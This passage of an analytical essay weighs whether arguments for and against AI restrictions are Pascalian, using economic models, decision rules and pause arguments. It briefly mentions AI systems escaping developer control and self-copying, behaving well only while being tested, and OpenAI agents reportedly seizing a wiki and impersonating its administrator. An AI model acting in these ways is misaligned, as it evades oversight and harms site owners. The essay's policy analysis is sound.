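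In a set of slides, Jones (November 2025) considers AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With risk aversion of 1, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, they should accept 2% or less, because extra consumption would add too little to their well-being to justify a higher risk of death. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, people should accept about 25% even with risk aversion of 3, because from a selfish point of view it makes no difference whether they die of cancer or are killed by AI.

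Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much less tolerance for risk. They calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept to raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, using a discount rate of 3%. This maximum is 45% if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 (the value they consider realistic), and about 0.001% if it is 2. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so growth can't compensate people who are already well off for much risk of death.

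The two lower figures depend on a questionable assumption, though. The formula needs some level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. Working backwards from their results, consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year, life would be worth living on little more than $1 a year. If we put the level at one fiftieth of today's consumption, or about $3 a day for that American, the same formula gives very different answers:

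| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk | With the level at one fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

So we can't use the model to decide whether Hubinger's 10% is tolerable. But it shows that people who agree about the probability of extinction can still disagree about a ban, because they value wealth and longer lives differently.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI. At 30% growth, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, so the figure is less absurd than it sounds. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety is more believable than the percentage because current spending is a tiny share of the economy, but it still assumes that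 extra money would make AI safer.

### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis can become Pascalian if the possible loss has no limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how this might happen without appealing to future generations or magic powers. Drawing on 22 climate studies, it very roughly estimates that doubling the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere has a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. People have no experience of such warming, so they can't learn from past data how quickly the probabilities shrink as the temperatures rise, and allowing for that ignorance gives the estimate a fat tail.

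Weitzman combined the fat tail with the common economic assumption that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under certain conditions, the expected loss is then infinite, a result known as his "dismal theorem".

The economist William Nordhaus replied with a simpler version in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He assumes that the probability density of a very low level of consumption *c* is roughly proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. If risk aversion α is above 1, the expected loss is finite only when *k* + 2 − α is greater than zero. The table shows what happens in his two examples each time consumption falls by another factor of ten.

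| | *k* = 1.5, α = 2.5 | *k* = 1, α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much less likely | 316 times | 100 times |
| How much worse | 32 times | 316 times |
| Contribution to the expected loss | a tenth as large | three times as large |
| Total expected loss | finite | infinite |

In the second example, each disaster is rarer than the last but adds more to the total, so the total grows without limit. The mugger's offers work the same way. A fat tail alone doesn't cause this, because the first example has one too.

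Nordhaus thinks it is unrealistic to assume, as Weitzman does, that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumption implies that we should pay whether the chance of an impact is one in 10 billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a death.

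He also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, the enormous damage they would do is irrelevant to what a government should do. On climate, he finds that evidence from the distant past puts an upper limit on warming, and that the distribution of past economic disasters doesn't have a fat enough tail to make the expected loss infinite.

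Weitzman himself avoids infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, similar to the value of a life but presumably very large. He accepts that the results then depend heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that the licensing law should pass however low the probability is. Growiec and Prettner make the loss from extinction finite by treating death as zero well-being, and the first calculation does so by valuing a life at $10 million. But Weitzman's warning about leaving out rare outcomes still holds. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, while a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million. An analyst who ignored extinction because it is unlikely would leave out almost all of the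 expected harm.

Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether tiny chances dominate a decision. His example is how far from an earthquake fault people should be allowed to build. A planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then adds those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, there is no best policy, and the distance depends on where the planner chooses to stop adding rarer earthquakes. Anyone who calculates the benefits of an AI law could run the same check.

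### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody trusts the estimates of them.

Maximin doesn't support the licensing law, even if the law would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. Because the law lowers the risk without removing it, extinction is still the worst outcome. The worst outcome with the law is also slightly worse than without it, since Americans would have spent $100 billion as well.

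If a worldwide ban removed the risk entirely, though, its worst outcome might be a poorer world with more disease, which is better than extinction. Maximin would then require the ban even if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10^100, whatever harm short of extinction the ban caused. But if advanced AI might also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, extinction is possible with or without the ban, and maximin no longer favors the ban. Maximin ignores the probabilities in all these cases.

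The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under special conditions. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they find unacceptable. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, which rules out Pascal's mugger.

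The first and third conditions are plausible for AI, but the second is much harder to meet. A rich, healthy person might not care much about becoming richer, but someone with cancer would care a great deal about a cure, and Jones's calculation shows how much that can matter. Deciding which threats are realistic also takes some judgement about probability, even if nobody assigns a number. Gardiner's conditions make maximin much more sensible, but only by bringing back some of what the simple rule leaves out.

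### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak one, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty. This is hard to disagree with, and it answers anyone who would pass no law without proof that AI will kill people. But it doesn't settle whether the licensing law is worth $100 billion, because it covers only cost-effective measures and doesn't provide a way to tell whether the law is one.

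A strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something dangerous. An AI company couldn't release a model until it had shown the model was safe. The standard of proof determines how demanding this rule is. If the company has to rule out every conceivable route to catastrophe, it can never release anything, and a critic can block a model just by describing a new route. If it only has to answer threats for which there is some evidence, the rule is much closer to ordinary safety regulation.

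The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle is paralysing, because precautions have risks of their own. A regulator who delays a drug to protect patients from side effects may let other patients die of the disease. A ban on powerful AI could delay medical treatments, or leave the technology to a country that takes less care. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both building powerful AI and banning it. The principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The swine flu adviser's table had this flaw, since it listed no harm from vaccination.

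This is a strong objection to using the principle as a complete decision rule, but it doesn't show that the risks on the two sides are equal. Many people may die if a cure is delayed, but humanity can still develop it later, whereas extinction is permanent. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes in some cases, as long as the government considers what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

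### Minimax regret

Regret, in decision theory, is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got if you had known what would happen. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the licensing law, with only Americans counted, the regrets are:

| | The law would prevent extinction | The law would make no difference |
|---|---|---|
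| Pass it | none | $100 billion |
| Don't pass it | $3,299.9 trillion | none |

The largest regret from passing the law is $100 billion, and the largest from not passing it is about 33,000 times as much, so minimax regret favors passing it. Unlike maximin, the rule supports a law that might fail, because it ignores harm that would happen whatever the government did. But in this form, minimax regret is as Pascalian as the wager, because the table contains no probabilities. The answer would be the same if the law had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making the difference.

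The rule can also lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes. Suppose there is a third possibility, that the law causes extinction by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. Passing the law and rejecting it would then both carry enormous possible regret, and the rule would favor rejecting it by only $200 billion, which is trivial next to the stakes.

A better version compares expected results across a range of probabilities. Suppose experts agree that the law cuts the risk by somewhere between one in a million and one in 1,000. Passing the law wastes $96.7 billion if the true figure is at the bottom of the range, while rejecting it loses $3.2 trillion if the figure is at the top, so minimax regret supports passing it. If the top of the range is one in 20,000 instead, rejecting the law loses at most $65 billion, so the rule supports rejecting it.

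This version's answer changes with the probability, so it isn't Pascalian. But the top of the range has a very large influence, so the range should include only estimates that people can defend with some evidence or argument. Otherwise, one alarmed forecaster could decide the policy by raising the top from one in 20,000 to one in 1,000.

### Policies that work across the range

A government can also use robust choice, which means looking for policies that do reasonably well on every estimate of the risk it takes seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor favor a demanding form of this, preferring policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible.

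A hypothetical alternative to the licensing law is a set of security standards for AI companies that would cost $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of ordinary cybercrime. The standards would also reduce the risk of extinction, but only by a tenth as much as the law would.

| If the law cuts the risk by | Net benefit of the law | Net benefit of the standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $3.2 trillion | $331 billion |
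| one in a million | −$96.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| one in a billion | almost −$100 billion | $1 billion |

The standards are worth having in every row, so people who disagree completely about extinction can all vote for them. Governments should therefore adopt such policies first. Stopping there would be a mistake, because in the first row a government that adopts only the standards gives up almost $2.9 trillion of benefit compared with the law.

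If Narayanan and Kapoor's test is a strict requirement, a law whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction would fail it whether that risk was 10% or zero. The probability makes no difference to the result, as in Pascal's wager, except that the test favors inaction rather than action. The test is more sensible as a way to choose what to do now, while the estimates are poor, than as a permanent limit on what a government may do.

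### Cheap steps first

In staged action, a government takes cheap, reversible steps immediately and takes expensive ones only if evidence it specified in advance appears. For AI, it might start with security standards, incident reports and outside testing, and prepare the licensing law without bringing it into force. The trigger for bringing it into force could be a test showing that a model can escape its developer's control and copy itself to other computers. The 1976 swine flu programme went wrong partly because it had no such trigger.

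The benefit of waiting can be large. Suppose the licensing law has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 90% chance of doing nothing.

- **Passing it now** has an expected benefit of $330 billion and costs $100 billion, for a gain of $230 billion.
- **Testing first** costs $1 billion and, let us suppose, shows for certain which case is true. The government then pays for the law only if it would work. The expected gain is 10% of $3.2 trillion, minus the $1 billion, or $319 billion.

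Testing first is better by $89 billion, assuming the law works just as well when passed later. If the delay reduces the law's benefit by more than about 27%, it is better to pass it now. The calculation also assumes that the test is reliable, and a misleading all-clear could be much worse than no test.

But the warning may come too late. An AI system might become dangerous between two tests, or behave well only while someone is testing it, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on whether astronomers are watching. Even a clear warning may not change what companies do.

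Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure would ruin both. Waiting may not protect a developer in this race, although uncertainty normally makes it wise to delay an expensive step that can't be undone. Suppose each developer believes that the new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever releases it. If the first developer waits, the second will release it, so the first still faces the 10% risk and also loses the prize. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race, because the expected harm is the same whether or not the first developer waits.

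Tan concludes that "warning shots", smaller disasters that everyone survives, wouldn't stop the race either, because there would still be only one winner. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe releases and having the winner share the prize. The result assumes that the danger is the same whoever releases the system. If one developer is more careful, or if both could make the system safer by waiting, the risks no longer cancel. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers who haven't started racing can agree to hold back, and keep to the agreement, if the expected disaster is bad enough.

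Companies may therefore ignore a trigger that each of them can interpret for itself. A government can make every domestic developer stop at the same point, which removes their fear of losing to one another. It can't make foreign developers stop without an agreement, and negotiating one could take years. A sensible staged plan would start those negotiations during the cheap first stage and set the trigger early enough for the expensive steps to work.

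## Which arguments for and against AI restrictions are Pascalian?

People on both sides of the debate over AI restrictions appeal to enormous stakes. Supporters say that restrictions might prevent extinction. Opponents say that they might cost humanity a cure for ageing, or let a dictatorship build superintelligence first. Five questions help to tell whether an argument of this kind is Pascalian:

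- Does the conclusion survive if only people now alive count?
- Does it change if the probability falls tenfold or a thousandfold?
- Could evidence move the probability?
- Is there an equally well-supported catastrophe on the other side?
- Does anyone estimate how much the action would change the risk, or only the baseline risk?

### A millionth of a percentage point

In 2013 Bostrom calculated what a very small cut in extinction risk might be worth. He used a figure of about 10^16 people living on Earth over the next billion years, which Balfour's mugger borrows. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, saves 10^16 × 10^-8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. That is a hundred times as good as saving a million people directly.

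If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same cut saves 80 lives, and saving a million people is 12,500 times better. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on counting people who don't exist yet. Nobody can check how many there will be, though it isn't a mistake to care about them. Benthall treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. He complains that people who warn about AI make the exposure enormous by counting every life until the sun burns out, but describe the hazard only vaguely, as "AI".

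The figure of 10^16 also depends on later centuries being extremely safe. If humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying out in each century after this one, it will last 100,000 centuries on average rather than ten million, and about 10^14 people will live. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk then saves a million lives in expectation, the same number as the direct rescue. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 per century, the reduction saves only 10,000 lives. So anyone who combines this calculation with a 10% risk from AI this century has to explain why later centuries will be at least 10,000 times safer.

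Lowering the probability eventually changes the answer, so on these figures the argument isn't fully Pascalian. A cut ten times smaller still saves ten million lives, but one 1,000 times smaller saves only 100,000, fewer than the direct rescue. The argument becomes fully Pascalian with Bostrom's larger estimate of 10^52 future lives, on which the cut is better than saving a million people unless it is smaller than 10^-46.

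No evidence could establish a number like that. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which gives it an expected value of 1.25 lives. But if the expert's figure is accurate only to within one in 100 quadrillion, the expected value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and the donor can't tell whether donating is better than saving one person for certain. Estimates of AI risk are far less accurate than that. No survey or experiment could distinguish a law that cuts the risk by 10^-8 from one that does nothing or raises it.

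Kowalczyk notes that Bostrom doesn't necessarily endorse the conclusion, but the worry is that someone else will. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking the calculation literally.

### Two shops and two catastrophes

The counterpart for AI of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that a precaution against one catastrophe might cause another.

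Balfour considers whether opposite far-fetched risks cancel out. After winning a pint, his mugger tells Pascal to choose his grocery shop carefully, because on the road to one of them he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an opposite story, in which the other shop's bright orange branding might put some future leader in a rash mood, and concludes that the risks balance and he can shop where he likes. The mugger replies that two possible stories need not be equally likely, and that with stakes this large, even the smallest difference in likelihood determines which shop Pascal should choose.

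The mugger's arithmetic is right, but Pascal has no evidence about the direction of the difference. Until somebody finds such evidence, it seems reasonable to treat these stories as cancelling each other out. The pint argument has the same weakness, and its conclusion also barely depends on the probability. On Balfour's figures, the £2 would still buy about two days of life if the mugger's story were 1,000 times less likely.

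Leben applies the objection to AI in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). He accepts that AI might destroy humanity, and treats this as an infinite loss. But humanity might also die out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. He finds both outcomes plausible, so he argues that the two infinite losses cancel. He concludes that we should build AI for its ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease.

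The cancellation works only because the losses are infinite. Suppose building AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and never building it has a 0.1% chance. If the loss is finite, building AI kills 100 times as many people in expectation as never building it. Leben's conclusion would be the same at any two probabilities above his threshold of plausibility, so his argument for building AI is almost as Pascalian as the wager. He is right that the calculation should include both catastrophes, but it should also include their probabilities.

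### What is wrong with muggers

Some very unlikely outcomes deserve attention and others seem ridiculous. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers, each in exchange for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second.

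Expected value can't explain this, and neither can a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities, because both treat the offers alike. Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles fits his understanding of how the world works, whereas the magic spell would force him to abandon it. He first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their picture of the world. But physicists are unsure which picture is right. Suppose a device in his garage would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is. If he thinks the two theories are equally likely, he shouldn't switch it on, however absurd the disaster looks under the rival theory.

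So he counts an outcome as outlandish only if it happens solely in models of the world that, taken together, get a tiny share of his confidence. A rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes, whatever the stakes. On this account even a fanatic can refuse the mugger, because a mugger who keeps raising his offer must eventually promise something outlandish.

Kaczmarek admits a problem with letting people choose whether to ignore outlandish outcomes. If two outlandish bets are equally likely to win and one has double the prize, a person could ignore only the larger prize and choose the worse bet. Requiring people to ignore outlandish outcomes would avoid this, but he leans towards letting them take such bets.

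His account helps explain why Hubinger's warning doesn't sound like a mugging to people who think that companies may soon build superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks they can't, and writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to create such machines, or even knows that they are possible. But someone who shares his view would have to be almost certain of it for extinction from AI to be outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. If he gives the opposite view even a 5% chance of being right, extinction isn't outlandish for him.

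### Eight million lives from mathematics

In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving research for AI safety, and set up an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. Timothy Gowers joined its advisory panel. Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

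This argument counts only living people, and it still works if the probability is much lower. A thousandth of the benefit would be about 8,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify a small institute. The conclusion holds at lower probabilities only because the work costs little, so the argument isn't Pascalian. If the reduction were a billion times smaller, the institute would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation.

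The weak point is the 0.1%, which Gowers introduces with an "if" and so supposes rather than estimates. It is also ambiguous. Saving eight million lives requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas removing 0.1% of a 10% risk would save about 800,000. A cut of 0.1 percentage points isn't absurd, since it is the work of about 20 people at 49 microdooms per career, the estimate from the naive model of AI safety work described earlier. But someone could replace the 0.1% with 0.0001% and no evidence would contradict them.

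A theory that helps people understand AI systems might also help companies build more powerful ones, so it isn't even certain whether the theory would lower the risk or raise it. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, at least in the short term.

### A pause and the cures it would delay

The case for a pause or a treaty starts from a large baseline risk. Hubinger put it above 10%, and Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put it at about 50%. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

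The strongest opposing argument comes from Bostrom, who now counts only people alive today. Building superintelligence, he argues, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

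(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *x* is below about 97%.

This looks fanatical, but the highest acceptable risk depends on the probability that the cure works. If a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise left people with 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 77%. With a one-in-1,000 chance, it would be about 3%.

The 97% also assumes that the alternative to launching now is never launching, which hardly anyone proposes. For a one-year pause, Bostrom's reasoning gives a much less extreme result. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies in a year. If launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, 90% of people survive in expectation. After a year's pause, 99.2% of people are still alive, so the pause helps if their chance of surviving the launch is above 90/99.2, or about 90.7%. This means the pause must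 cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

| Risk if launched now | Cut needed from a year's pause | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 percentage points | under 1% |
| 10% | 0.7 percentage points | 7% |
| 1% | 0.8 percentage points | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 percentage points | impossible |

A pause could easily be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is 10% but couldn't be if it is 0.1%, so neither side's argument has to be Pascalian. Bostrom's own models make short pauses harder to justify. They assume that everyone has a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but is more than three times the present death rate. At that rate, a year's pause would have to cut a 10% risk by 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

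All these figures assume that superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly every death. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall from 97% to 33%.

Counting future people reverses the conclusion. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective all things considered. Haggstrom is unimpressed by such disclaimers. He also objects that the paper leaves out consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent is a reasonable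 demand even if the expected benefits are large, but none of the five questions covers it.

Delay could also forfeit wealth, but how much depends on what a government stops. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, proposes halting research on AI that builds its own successors. She argues that much of the money still to be made from AI would come from using the technology of the last two years, which the halt wouldn't prevent.

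### If the pause never ends

Opponents also fear that a pause would become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment would collapse and be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence is worse than "even a moderate existential risk". Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses help in case he can never get warm again.

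Grace also calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of underregulation. Taken alone, Grace's comparison of stakes and wolajacy's are both Pascalian. Grace's would support a law even if it had almost no chance of helping, and wolajacy's would rule out a pause even if it had almost no chance of lasting forever.

Assigning probabilities makes the disagreement more manageable. On Bostrom's assumptions, a pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have to cut a 10% risk of catastrophe to about 5.4% to be worthwhile, even ignoring the deaths during the pause. If the chance of it becoming permanent were 0.1%, cutting the risk by about 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

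### If a rival wins

Dario Amodei, quoted by Lifland, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A dictatorship with superintelligence could be a catastrophe for people now alive, so this argument doesn't depend on the interests of distant generations. But "must not allow" sets no limit on how much extinction risk is worth accepting to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

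Suppose a pause makes a rival's victory 20 percentage points more likely. If that victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the pause has to cut the risk of extinction by at least two points to be worthwhile. If it would be just as bad, the pause has to cut the risk by at least 20 points, which is impossible when the baseline risk is only 10%. Intelligence about the rival's chips and models could improve the estimate of 20 points, but how bad the victory would be is partly a moral question.

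Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement. If China refused to negotiate, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wrote that China had to become "properly scared". That might happen if progress is gradual. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects that the danger would then become visible in existing systems, which would make an agreement not to build superintelligence more plausible than people assume.

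### If restrictions raise the risk

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that leading companies can afford costly safety work only while they are ahead. If they paused alone, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but a treaty that also bound the trailing companies would largely avoid it.

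Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, research might move into secret military programmes, or computing power might pile up and make progress explosive once the pause ends. Each is possible, but he doesn't say how likely any is. A list of ways AI could kill everyone has the same limitation, and people who find one list unconvincing should be equally sceptical of the other. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply particular policies.

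Some critics go further and say that merely talking about extinction fuels an arms race and attracts investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in investment. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction.

### Reporting incidents

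The argument for requiring companies to report serious incidents doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and impersonated one of its administrators. Prompt reports help the owners of hacked websites even if AI never kills anyone.

Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he still wants governments to intervene because he considers OpenAI's experiments negligent. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at zero can accept his reasoning. But harms on the scale of hacked websites would not by themselves justify a worldwide ban.

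### Where the questions disagree

| Argument | Works for living people alone? | Depends on the probability? | Could evidence move it? | Weighs the opposite catastrophe? | Estimates the difference made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2013 calculation | no | only at first | no | no | assumes it |
| Balfour's pint | no | hardly | no | no | invents it |
| Leben's case for building AI | no | hardly | somewhat | yes | no |
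| Gowers's remark | yes | only for huge falls | somewhat | no | supposes it |
| Pause because of a 10% risk | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | rarely |
| Bostrom's 2026 case for speed | yes | yes | yes | yes | assumes it |
| A rival must not win | yes | yes, but often unstated | yes | sometimes | rarely |
| Restrictions backfire | yes | yes, but often unstated | yes | sometimes | rarely |
| Incident reporting | yes | no | yes | little to weigh | not needed |

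Balfour's pint argument and the case for incident reporting would both still hold if extinction were a thousand times less likely. The pint argument holds because the stakes are astronomical, while incident reporting has benefits besides preventing extinction. So an argument that holds even when the probability is much lower is suspicious only if it relies on the size of the catastrophe.

Counting only living people removes the most extravagant argument for caution, but it also makes Bostrom's case for speed look strongest. A policy that looks good whether or not we count future people is better supported than one that depends on either choice.

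Relying on a tiny probability doesn't always make an argument bad. Kowalczyk imagines a captain who can either rescue one person from a small island with certainty or try to rescue four people from a large island, which he has a one-in-three chance of reaching. If nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five people has a 3-in-15 chance of rescue if he heads for the small island and a 4-in-15 chance if he heads for the large one. They should all want him to try for the large one. It shouldn't matter who is where, so heading for the large island is better even if the captain knows who is on which island. The same reasoning applies however small the chance of reaching the large island, as long as enough people are on it.

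This is a strong defence of taking small chances to save living people. With eight billion people alive, a greater than one-in-eight-billion chance of saving everyone is better than certainly saving one person. The argument doesn't extend as easily to Bostrom's 10^16 potential future lives, because someone who never exists hasn't been left to die.

The pause remains the most disputed case. Its supporters point to a baseline risk that isn't tiny, and its opponents point to deaths from delay that they can count, but neither side has a good estimate of how much safer a one-year pause would make AI. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Researchers could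 start testing that expectation now by measuring how quickly they fix dangerous behaviour in each new model.
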